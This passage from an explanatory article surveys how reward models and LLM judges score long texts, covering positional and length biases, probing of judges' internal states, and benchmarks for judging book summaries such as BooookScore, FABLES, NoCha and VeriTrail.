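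In the simplest design, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. For example, a state might have only three numbers: 2 for polish, 3 for detail and 1 for the presence of a contradiction. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the score is 2 + 1.5 + 0 = 3.5. The contradiction doesn't affect the score, even though the state contains that information, because its weight is 0. A weight of −2 on the third number would lower the score to 1.5.

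For the hospital's scanner report, a classifier would have to get four things right:

1. The states around "62%" on page two must record that this was the scanner's use last year, although nothing yet suggests that the figure will matter.
2. At "94%" on page eight, attention must find the earlier figure, and a later layer must register the conflict.
3. A trace of the conflict must reach the last token, along with everything else the state has to represent.
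4. The final weights must turn that trace into a lower score.

Length makes the second step harder. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a match score. Suppose the figure on page two scores 5 points higher than every other token, so its weight is e^5, or about 148, times that of each other token. In a 400-token passage it gets 148/(148 + 399), or 27% of the total weight. In a 4,000-token report it gets 148/(148 + 3,999), or 3.6%. Real models have many attention units per layer and can learn much larger score gaps, so length doesn't necessarily prevent them from picking out the figure.

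An LLM judge that reasons before its verdict has an advantage here. If it writes "page two gives 62%", that sentence becomes part of its input, close to the verdict, and each word it writes adds another pass through all the layers. A judge that must answer with only a number bases its rating on the state at the last token of the prompt, much as a classifier does, although the prompt can specify what to look for.

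Attention in reward models may also favor the end of a text. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (2025) examined a reward model trained on a public set of chat preferences. It divided each test conversation into ten equal stages and tracked how attention accumulated. Attention grew steadily when the model chose the right response but jumped in the later stages when it chose the wrong one. The paper concludes that too much attention to late tokens makes the model lose information from earlier in the text. The evidence is a correlation, so difficult pairs could instead cause both the late attention and the mistakes.

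### How a score moves as a text unfolds

A sequence classifier produces an output at every token, but developers normally use only the last one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* introduces a way of training the others, called temporally coherent reward modeling. It adds two penalties to the usual preference loss for each response:

0.01 × sum of (score at this token − final score)²

0.1 × sum of (score at this token − score at the next token)²

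The first penalty pulls every intermediate score towards the final one, and the second discourages sudden jumps. Both penalties treat the later score as fixed during training, so they adjust only the earlier one.

The intermediate scores become forecasts of the final score. Under a squared penalty, the best forecast is the average final score, so if half the responses that begin in a certain way end up with a 2 and half with a 6, the model should output 4 at that point. A low score halfway through means that responses like this one usually turn out badly, and is not a grade for the part already read.

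The paper tests these forecasts by cutting both responses in a pair to half their length and checking whether the model can already identify the preferred one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Base model | Standard, first half | Coherent, first half | Standard, whole response | Coherent, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
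| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

Standard models are close to chance accuracy halfway through a response. Their intermediate outputs are mostly noise because training didn't give those outputs a meaning. The coherent models are far more accurate at the halfway point but no more accurate on whole responses.

For Qwen3 32B, the first half of each response is enough to pick the winner in 88.9% of the preference pairs, and the second half adds only 4.7 points. A response that starts well usually continues well, so a reward model can predict most preferences in pairs like these without learning how the end of a text relates to its beginning.

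One example in the paper asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response gives 10 where it should give 8. The standard model's score fluctuates throughout, while the coherent model's score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right. When the answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" is "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", the score falls after "Rome" and partly recovers once the addition proves correct. The score often jumps again at the end-of-text token, because until then the response could still add or correct something.

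Because the final score is the sum of these changes, a developer can see which words raised or lowered it. If a coherent model detects the contradiction in the scanner report, its score should drop at "94%" on page eight. But the published examples are very short, and the training responses were at most 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words.

The method is also much weaker at locating errors than at predicting preferences. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a coherent model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.7 out of 100 after training on general preferences and 44.9 after training on mathematics. The best model in the comparison, a much larger one trained on solutions with every step labelled, scored 78.3.

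### Long-form RewardBench

Huang and colleagues built Long-form RewardBench to test reward models on long responses. It has five subsets: open questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing, and mathematical reasoning. In the first four, the judge picks the best of four responses, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In mathematics, it chooses between a correct and an incorrect solution. Other language models supplied the labels for the first four subsets, so a high score on those subsets means agreement with those models.

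The table gives average lengths in tokens, followed by the percentage of correct choices. All the judges date from 2024 or 2025.

| | Questions | Retrieval | Chat | Writing | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, preferred responses | 1,463 | 995 | 2,286 | 2,779 | 6,182 | 3,208 |
| Length, rejected responses | 1,013 | 640 | 1,719 | 2,090 | 5,878 | 2,741 |
| Skywork V2 3B (classifier) | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
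| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
| Allen Institute 70B (classifier) | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 60.9 |

The leading judges have nearly equal overall scores, but their scores on individual kinds of text differ. The small Skywork classifier is almost 30 points ahead of the others on open questions but has the lowest score in the table on retrieval. An overall score of 75% is therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge will do on one kind of text.

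Preferred responses were also longer on average in every subset, by 33 to 55% outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that a longer answer often contains more useful detail. But a judge that favored length would pick some of the preferred responses without assessing their organization.

Mathematics comes closest to testing whether a conclusion follows from what precedes it. Most classifiers scored around 70% on it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded 90%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which a classifier can't produce. But with a math problem, unlike a report on whether to buy a scanner, a judge that writes out its working can also solve the problem itself and compare final answers without following the argument in either solution.

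The LLM judges' results in the table come from showing them all the candidates together. Huang and colleagues also had them score each response separately:

| Judge | Selecting the best | Scoring each separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6 | 40.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2 | 36.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 41.1 |

Much of this gap probably comes from ties, because a judge fails an item if it gives any other response the same score as the best one. Suppose a judge never scores a worse response above the best one, but each of the three worse responses has a 20% chance of tying with it. The judge would pass only 0.8³, or 51%, of items. Classifiers avoid this problem because their scores have many decimal places, though a difference in the third decimal place may mean nothing.

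So a judge with a low result for separate scoring may still have detected the differences between the responses. The result matters to developers who use such scores, because a rating of 8 for both a sound report and a flawed one doesn't help them tell the two apart, even if the judge detected the flaws.

### Errors inserted into long responses

Huang and colleagues also tested whether an error's position affects a judge's chance of catching it. Gemini 2.5 answered 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of a response, and a similar but true or harmless statement at the same place in the other copy. This is a good control because both copies contain the same kind of insertion. There was one insertion per 1,000 tokens, and there were 7,200 pairs in all. That total is consistent with one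 pair per insertion, since 1 + 2 + … + 8 is 36, and 36 × 100 instructions × 2 kinds of error is 7,200.

The test covered only two judges, both from 2024. GPT-4o did well on responses of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens but got worse on longer ones. It also missed more errors in the middle than at either end. Earlier research had found the same weakness in models searching long documents for a fact. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a classifier, held up better on longer responses but was more accurate when the error came near the end.

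Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier's bias comes from preference training. The two texts in a preference pair begin with the same instruction and differ only after it, so the model may learn to concentrate on the later part. But the bias may already be present before preference training. In the damage tests with CHORD, the last-token state of a Qwen model with no preference training responded far more strongly to an off-topic sentence at the end of a passage than to one at the beginning.

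The inserted errors were local. A reader could recognize a harmful phrase without seeing the rest of the response, and GPT-4o wrote each false statement to fit the text around it. If a judge misses such an error, its score is unlikely to reflect subtler problems in the same part of the text. Catching every error would not show that a judge assesses global structure, because a judge that read each paragraph in isolation could do the same.

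Newer models show less bias towards particular positions, at least in a related task. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges to rate the similarity of two documents from 0 to 100. The documents were Wikipedia extracts of up to 19 sentences, identical except for one sentence in which the researchers had inserted "not", swapped "and" and "or", or replaced a name. GPT-4o took off up to 5.3 points more when the change came in the first half, and Gemma 4 up to 6.0. For the other five, including three GPT-5.6 models and Claude 5 Sonnet, the difference was about a point or less. Gemma's bias for negated sentences fell from 6.0 points to 0.9 when the prompt no longer explained what each score range meant, so the bias depended on the prompt as well as the model.

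Aksoy and colleagues also varied the surrounding text, placing the altered sentence either in its original article or among sentences from an unrelated one. In 19 of 21 combinations of judge and alteration, the alteration lowered the score more in the original article. A negated sentence can contradict its own article but not an unrelated one, so the judges may have been responding to the contradiction. They may also have given less weight to a change in a sentence unrelated to the rest of the document. Under either explanation, the scores depended on more than the altered sentence, which is modest evidence against the view that the judges respond only to local cues.

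The size of the penalty varied widely between models. When one sentence in a document of 15 to 19 was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or more, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. Sol may have been lenient because it was told to rate similarity, and 18 of 19 sentences in such a pair can be identical. A judge of quality should weigh the negation by its consequences, since altering one sentence in the scanner report is enough to reverse what the evidence supports.

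### Length, hedging and format

A judge's score can also change for reasons unrelated to a text's argument, of which length is the best known. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal and colleagues, investigated the correlation between length and reward in RLHF, and later studies often cite it for reward models' tendency to favor longer responses.

Not all newer reward models prefer longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer averaging about 184 words, a correct one of 171, and a padded correct one of 477. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than guessing between the two shorter answers, but it usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models recognized the short correct answer more often than the padded one, and sometimes chose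 a short wrong answer instead. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, the correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models. A correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may be better. The mathematics test is more informative because it varies length while keeping the answer correct.

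Fein and colleagues could also reduce the effect of length by editing the last-token state. They averaged the states for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and treated the difference as a direction p that represents length. They then removed that direction from each state h:

new h = h − (p · h) p

For example, if the state is (3, 4) and the length direction is (1, 0), removing the length component leaves (0, 4). Doing this for the DeBERTa model cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Much of the DeBERTa model's length effect was evidently in a part of the state that could be removed without much harm to its other judgments.

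Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model with this bias might prefer a report that overstates its claims to one that qualifies them when the evidence is thin. But the study tested short factual and mathematical answers, so the effect on reports is a guess.

Format can matter more than content. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to pairs of responses from the original RewardBench. The edits preserved either the meaning of the texts or the reason for preferring one to the other. Some paraphrased both responses, while others put ten quotation marks on each side of the text or added typos. They tested seven classifiers and three generative reward models, which were among the best available at the time.

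In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy came from scoring boxed answers higher. The swap was one of 28 edits, and the classifier that ranked first on the original pairs lost that position after 18 of them.

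Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding a penalty for the squared difference between the two scores. On ordinary chat, the edits then lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, down from 15.3. The improvement extended to edits other than paraphrasing, but accuracy on the original pairs fell by about 3 points.

These experiments make harmless changes to a text but don't damage its structure, so they are only half of a perturbation test. A reward model could react to quotation marks and still detect a contradiction.

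### What a judge's state contains and its score omits

If a rating misses a flaw, researchers can examine the judge's internal state to see whether the information was there. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, did this for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The texts were 1,600 machine-written news summaries, each a few sentences long. Three experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. The method has five steps:

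1. Ask the judge to rate a summary on one criterion. Compute the rating as G-Eval does, as an average weighted by probability, and round it.
2. Record the judge's state at the last token of the prompt, just before it gives the rating. The main results use layer 53, near the output of both models.
3. Pass the state through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites it as a much longer list in which only a few dozen entries, or about a hundred, are not zero. Each entry is called a feature.
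4. Keep the features that are active disproportionately often on summaries the experts rated highly, or on those they rated poorly. For coherence, this left 74 features for Gemma and 57 for Qwen.
5. Fit a simple model, called a probe, that predicts the expert rating from those features. The probe learns from 1,280 summaries and takes its test on the other 320.

The table shows agreement with the experts' median rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance.

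| Criterion | Gemma's rating | Gemma probe | Qwen's rating | Qwen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe agreed with the experts more closely than the judge's own rating did in seven of the eight comparisons, although the two gains for relevance were within the margin of error. The rating did better only for Gemma on consistency. The sparse autoencoder wasn't essential, since a probe on the unmodified state reached 0.679 for coherence in both models.

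A probe has an unfair advantage because it learns from expert ratings, while the judge has only a prompt. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained another model on the same ratings, using only the probabilities the judge gave to the five possible scores. The probe still did better on coherence for both judges, so differences in how the judges and experts use the scale don't fully explain the gap. They also trained a model on 13 surface properties, such as length, punctuation and repeated phrases. It reached only 0.138 for coherence, so the probe is unlikely to have relied on such cues alone.

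The judges' fluency ratings are an example of a failure to report. The experts gave 86% of the summaries full marks, but both judges usually rated them lower, probably because the summaries were entirely in lower case and the prompt told the judges to penalize capitalization errors. Even so, the judges' ratings before rounding had a weakly positive correlation with the experts' (Kendall's tau of 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen). The judges could partly distinguish the more fluent summaries, but they put most of the summaries too low on the scale. Training on the judge's five probabilities corrected most of this error, raising Gemma's agreement from −0.419 to 0.380.

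The result for coherence is evidence that the judge's internal state held information its rating left out. However, a probe shows only that the state contains enough information to predict the expert rating, not that the judge used that information or could have used it. It is also unclear what the selected features represent, because published descriptions of the ones from Gemma mostly mention numbers and code. The same articles and summarization programs could appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe might partly recognize which program wrote a summary. The result also may not hold for a 3,000-word report, because a summary of a few sentences barely tests the judge's ability to carry information forward.

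The same method could test that case. A researcher would train a probe on the states for consistent and contradictory reports, including harmless edits as controls to keep the probe from learning to detect editing instead of contradictions. If the probe detected contradictions in new reports but the ratings stayed the same, the judge's states would contain information that its ratings did not reflect. A finer scale might then help, as might comparing two drafts directly or using the probe itself. If the probe did no better than chance, information about the contradiction probably never reached the last token. Changing the scale would not help then, and the judge would need to process the report differently, for example by keeping a log of claims as it read.

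## Judging summaries of whole books

The worst faults in a 600-word summary of a novel often lie in how it represents the 100,000 or more words it condenses. It may leave out a main character, spend half its length on the last few chapters, or give a motive that a later scene shows to be false. A summary can have any of these faults and still read well. A judge that reads only the summary can assess its coherence, but it needs the book to check for these faults, and the evidence may be hundreds of pages apart.

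### Two ways to condense a book

In 2023, GPT-4 could process about 8,000 tokens at a time, so a novel did not fit into one prompt. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways around this limit, both of which start by cutting the book into chunks.

- Hierarchical merging: the model summarizes each chunk separately, merges the summaries in groups, and repeats the merging until one summary remains.
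- Incremental updating: the model reads the chunks in order and revises a running summary after each one, compressing it whenever it gets too long.

Merging and updating fail in different ways. With merging, the model summarizes a late chapter without having read the earlier ones, so it may mistake a flashback for a present event or treat a returning character as new. With updating, the model has the story so far, but each step is harder because it must choose what to add or drop and whether to reorganize. Any revision can also lose details from earlier in the book. The books in the study averaged 190,000 tokens, or about 46 chunks of 4,096 tokens. If each revision had a 98% chance of keeping a given detail from the first chunk, the detail would have about a 40% chance of surviving all 45 revisions.

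Some newer models can read a whole novel in one prompt, but the older approach is still used. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) note that developers increasingly build systems in which later steps use text the model generated in earlier ones, and that each step can introduce errors.

### Coherence judged without the book

Chang and colleagues collected 100 books from the previous year, because models have often memorized famous books along with their published summaries. GPT-4 summarized each book by both methods. Four annotators with proofreading experience then read the summaries without the books, highlighted every confusing passage and wrote a question about it. They marked 840 errors in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Length explains part of the difference. Calculated from the published error rates, the average length was about 38 sentences for the updated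 summaries and about 28 for the merged ones. Per hundred sentences, the updated summaries had 22 errors and the merged ones had 13.

The researchers sorted the errors into eight types. The table gives an example of each, the number of errors per hundred sentences, and how much of the summary a judge must read to find the error.

| Error | Example | Updating | Merging | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
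| Entity omission | A "mysterious man" introduces Proctor to a new belief, but who is he? | 7.30 | 3.71 | The sentence, then the rest to rule out an explanation |
| Event omission | Watchmen capture Proctor on a mission to find Caeli, but what became of Caeli? | 4.25 | 2.27 | The same |
| Causal omission | Proctor asks Callista about an investigation, but why would she know anything? | 2.75 | 1.21 | The same |
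| Discontinuity | The story jumps to Thea's life in a new settlement | 2.23 | 1.56 | Neighbouring sentences |
| Duplication | Proctor needs money for a school roof, twice | 2.12 | 1.18 | Two passages |
| Salience | A father's flight causes a chase on a pier that leads nowhere | 1.42 | 1.03 | The whole summary |
| Inconsistency | Proctor marries his brother to a woman who is apparently their mother | 0.97 | 1.03 | Two passages |
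| Language | "Despite" her love for him, Deborah is heartbroken by his decision | 0.82 | 0.71 | The sentence |

Only language errors are visible in a single sentence, so the list of error types goes beyond local cues. But the three kinds of omission, which make up 65% of the errors in updated summaries and 57% in merged ones, usually start from a local cue. A judge that reads "a mysterious man", for example, only has to check whether another sentence says who he is. Salience errors depend most on the whole summary, because a judge can't tell that an incident leads nowhere until it has read to the end.

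The automatic metric, also called BooookScore, has GPT-4 look for the same eight errors. For each sentence, GPT-4 receives definitions of the errors, two annotated example summaries, the full summary and the sentence in question. It either describes an error or answers "No confusion". The score is

BooookScore = sentences with no confusion / all sentences

A summary with 30 sentences, three of them faulty, scores 27/30, or 90%. A sentence with two errors counts once.

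To test the metric, Chang and colleagues showed annotators the errors that GPT-4 had reported in summaries those annotators had not marked. The annotators agreed with 78.2% of them, and with 79.7% of the errors that other people had marked. GPT-4's reports were about as trustworthy as a person's. However, nobody measured how many errors GPT-4 missed, so a judge that reported only the most obvious error in each summary would do very well on this test.

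The average scores are some indirect evidence that GPT-4 did not miss too much. The updated summaries scored 82.1 with human annotations and 82.4 with GPT-4's, and the merged ones scored 89.4 and 90.8. But GPT-4 and the annotators could reach the same average while flagging different sentences, and GPT-4 was more sensitive to omissions and less sensitive to duplication and language errors.

### What a count of faulty sentences leaves out

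BooookScore can respond to the order of a summary because GPT-4 has the whole summary in its prompt, unlike factuality scores that add up separate atomic facts. If someone swaps the two halves of a 30-sentence summary, the new opening may mention people who haven't been introduced, and the transition in the middle may be abrupt. If GPT-4 flags three sentences, the score drops to 90%. Three sentences with ambiguous pronouns would lower the score just as much, although the swap misleads the reader about the order of events. The metric doesn't weight errors by severity or score the summary's overall structure separately.

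A badly planned summary need not lose points on BooookScore. It could give 25 of its 30 sentences to the first third of a novel and only five to the rest, and every sentence could still be clear. BooookScore counts an omission only when the summary mentions something without explaining it, so it doesn't penalize a summary for leaving out a character entirely. Since GPT-4 never receives the book, a perfectly coherent summary of a different novel would score 100%.

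In one of the study's examples, Claude 2 summarized *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, and left out the first generation's entire story. It had read the book in chunks of 88,000 tokens. Yet its summaries from chunks of that size averaged 90.3 with merging and 90.9 with updating, among the highest scores in the study. GPT-4's updated summaries, from chunks of 2,048 tokens, scored 82.5.

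The annotators' preferences also depended on more than coherence. Given pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred the merged one for structure in 59% of cases and the updated one in 35%. For detail, they preferred the updated one in 83% and the merged one in 11%. Overall, they preferred the merged summaries by 54% to 44%, and their preferences between summaries did not correlate with BooookScore.

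Chang and colleagues tried asking GPT-4 to annotate a whole summary at once. It raised too many trivial questions and agreed poorly with people, so their metric works sentence by sentence. A 2026 model might handle the larger task better, but only if it is instructed to do it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) defines coherence for its judge in terms of "surface readability and linguistic quality", and has it score coverage of the source separately, under "informativeness". A judge following these definitions could give full marks for coherence to a readable summary with a muddled overall structure.

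### Checking claims against the whole book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired 14 annotators who had already read the novels for pleasure, which avoided the cost of paying people to read them. The annotators listed 26 books from 2023 and 2024, averaging 121,000 tokens. Five models summarized the books by hierarchical merging, in about 594 tokens on average, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. For each claim, an annotator decided whether the book supported it and gave a reason, with quotations where possible. Claude 3 Opus was the most accurate, with 91% of its claims faithful to the book, and Mixtral was the least, with 69%.

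The researchers then asked LLM judges to label the claims about seven of the shorter books, of which 654 were faithful and 69 unfaithful. The table reports F1, which combines precision and recall, separately for each label. The last two rows show calculated scores for a hypothetical judge that gives every claim the same label.

| Judge and evidence | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
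| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 30.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quotations chosen by annotators | 67.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five passages found by keyword search | 77.9 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, entire book | 93.2 | 38.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, entire book | 95.5 | 58.2 |
| Always "faithful" | 95.0 | 0 |
| Always "unfaithful" | 0 | 17.4 |

Claude 3 Opus's F1 of 95.5 on faithful claims is only slightly above the 95.0 that a judge would get by approving everything. Its F1 of 58.2 on unfaithful claims is more informative. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have caught about 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims and raised about 29 false alarms. It also caught none of the unfaithful claims in its own summaries. There were too few of these for a firm conclusion, but people are most likely to overlook a summarizer's mistakes when it rarely makes them.

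GPT-4 Turbo did better with the entire book than with the quotations the annotators had chosen, which suggests that a few sentences often don't contain enough context to settle a claim. Kim and colleagues' analysis of 205 unfaithful claims supports this explanation. Half of the claims required indirect reasoning to refute, while the book directly contradicted only 37%. For example, one summary claimed that a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business, when the father was bribing people to get him his dream job. One annotator said that the right citation for claims about a book's style or purpose would be the whole book.

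Even perfect claim checking would miss many of the problems that the annotators described in their general comments. Depending on the model, they criticized 52 to 85% of summaries for omitting important information and 33 to 62% for errors of chronology. At least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the book's ending. Omitting information or overemphasizing the ending adds no false claim for a checker to find, and neither does implying a misleading order of events without stating it, as in MontageLie.

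### Claims that need evidence from across a novel

FABLES had few unfaithful claims, and a judge could get credit for labeling a claim correctly for a bad reason. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, NoCha, to address both problems. Readers of 67 novels, nearly all from 2023 or 2024, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differed in a single point. A model is given the whole book and one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

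An example on the NoCha website comes from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, an expert called Nusis can't work out which type of portal a "reagents key" opens, while in the false claim she succeeds. The key is actually a cure for poisoning and opens no portal, so a judge that knows this can reject the false claim even if it can't find a passage describing her failure.

GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of pairs correct. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41.0%. None of the open models beat random guessing. New annotators who had read the same books checked 152 single claims and agreed with the intended label on 148, or 97.4%. GPT-4o was right on about 77% of single claims, which is a fairer comparison than its 55.8% because credit for a pair requires two correct answers.

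For 121 pairs from eight books, annotators also recorded how much of the book a reader needed to verify the claim. The table gives the average accuracy of the six closed models, and then GPT-4o's accuracy when it received only the 5 or 50 excerpts that a keyword search ranked highest.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
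| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| The book as a whole | 47.9% | 41.6% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

Accuracy falls as the evidence spreads out, as one would expect if judges are better at finding one statement than at combining several. But the figure for one or two sentences is imprecise, because it comes from only 15 pairs (12.4% of 121), and the difference between a passage and the whole book is only 6 points. Claims that need more evidence may also be harder for other reasons, such as depending on what a character privately believes.

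To control for the difficulty of the claims, the researchers gave models the same claims about short stories with either the relevant story alone or the entire collection, about 129,000 tokens. Adding the other, irrelevant stories lowered Claude 3 Opus's accuracy by as much as 44.5 percentage points. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had smaller but substantial drops, while the two Gemini models changed little. For at least some 2024 judges, then, much of the problem was the amount of text rather than the reasoning.

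A correct label was also weak evidence that a model had understood the story. Three of the researchers checked the explanations given with correct labels for books they had read. They found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. In one case, Claude 3 Opus correctly accepted a claim about a conversation on a boat but misidentified who had carried out the rescue before it, confusing the scene with one much later in the book.

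### Later tests and ways to read less

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the best NoCha score had risen to 67.4% by February 2025, achieved by OpenAI's o1-preview. Much stronger models have replaced o1-preview since its release in September 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what a current judge can do.

Pham and colleagues trained small models to check claims about novels. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the training claims directly from a full book, its reasoning cited the wrong chapters for 29% of the claims. Having models first compress each book into chapter outlines and a summary, and then write the claims from these, cut the rate to 5%. Training on such claims raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 27.9% to 76.0% on claims of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha, where human readers wrote the claims. Those claims often depended on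 details that an outline leaves out. A judge can therefore do well on a test built from outlines and still do poorly on claims written by people who have read the book.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested a way of checking claims without reading the whole book each time. They generated new summaries of 22 of the FABLES books by hierarchical merging and kept all the intermediate summaries. VeriTrail, their method, works backwards:

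1. Take a claim from the final summary and look at the texts that the model merged to write it.
2. Have a model select the sentences that support or contradict the claim, and give a verdict.
3. Move to the texts from which those passages came, and repeat until reaching the book.
4. Reject the claim after a set number of consecutive "not supported" verdicts.

The data had 734 claims, most of them supported. "Correct alarms" is the share of rejected claims that really were unsupported.

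| Method | Unsupported claims caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole book | 17.7% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole book | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o, 15 retrieved chunks | 69.8% | 39.6% |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, stops after three rejections | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, stops after one rejection | 86.5% | 44.1% |

The comparison with whole-book reading varies both the method and the model, since Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o for VeriTrail but other models to read the entire book. GPT-4o with retrieved chunks is a fairer comparison. It caught nearly as many unsupported claims as the stricter version of VeriTrail but raised far more false alarms. VeriTrail can also show at which stage an error probably entered the summary. But it checks each claim independently, so, like FABLES, it can't detect a missing subplot.

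Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, had the judge read even less. Their benchmark, HAMLET, covers 16 novels, mostly from 2025, divided into chunks of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o listed the key facts in each chunk at three levels, from its central theme to fine details, and wrote questions about them. A model answered each question with the full book in its prompt, but the judge, also GPT-4o, checked the answer against only the relevant chunk and its key facts. The automatic evaluation agreed with experts more than 90% of the time.

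This works because every question has an answer in a known place. It measures well whether a model can find and report what happens in one part of a novel. But the central theme of a 4,000-token chunk is not the theme of the novel, and high agreement on these answers doesn't show that GPT-4o could judge a summary of the entire plot.

In the newest benchmark, *LongNovel* (2026), judges score whole summaries. Its 600 test cases come from Chinese novels and from English books in an older collection, with sources of roughly 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. The judge scores the summary's consistency with the source from 0 to 5, names the types of error and gives reasons. The eight error types include false causes, wrong times and reversed logic, which are closer to global structure than a wrong name is. The models tested include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and *LongNovel*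 concludes that the task remains challenging.

Two features of *LongNovel* make it a less direct test of global reading than the length of its texts suggests. First, one method of creating errors starts from human summaries of sections of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, so the evidence against some errors may lie in a single section, which the judge has to find but not combine with others. Second, the English texts come from BookSum. *Speak, Memory*, a 2023 study that Chang and colleagues cite, found that many of BookSum's books were among those GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorized best. Chang and colleagues also got GPT-4 to complete several of BookSum's reference summaries from their opening words. A judge might therefore recognize some errors without using the supplied text.

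### Summaries written from memory

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries written from memory with summaries written from the full text. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 25 classics both ways, including *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. For the first set, the models received only the title and author. For the second, they received the full text without the title, and an instruction not to use prior knowledge.

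Each model wrote five summaries of each kind per book, which made 25 pairs. Both models then judged every pair, giving 1 if the summary from memory was more complete, −1 if the one from the text was, and 0 for a tie. If a judge prefers the summary from memory in 5 pairs and the one from the text in 18, with two ties, the book's total is 5 − 18 = −13. Totals can range from −25 to 25.

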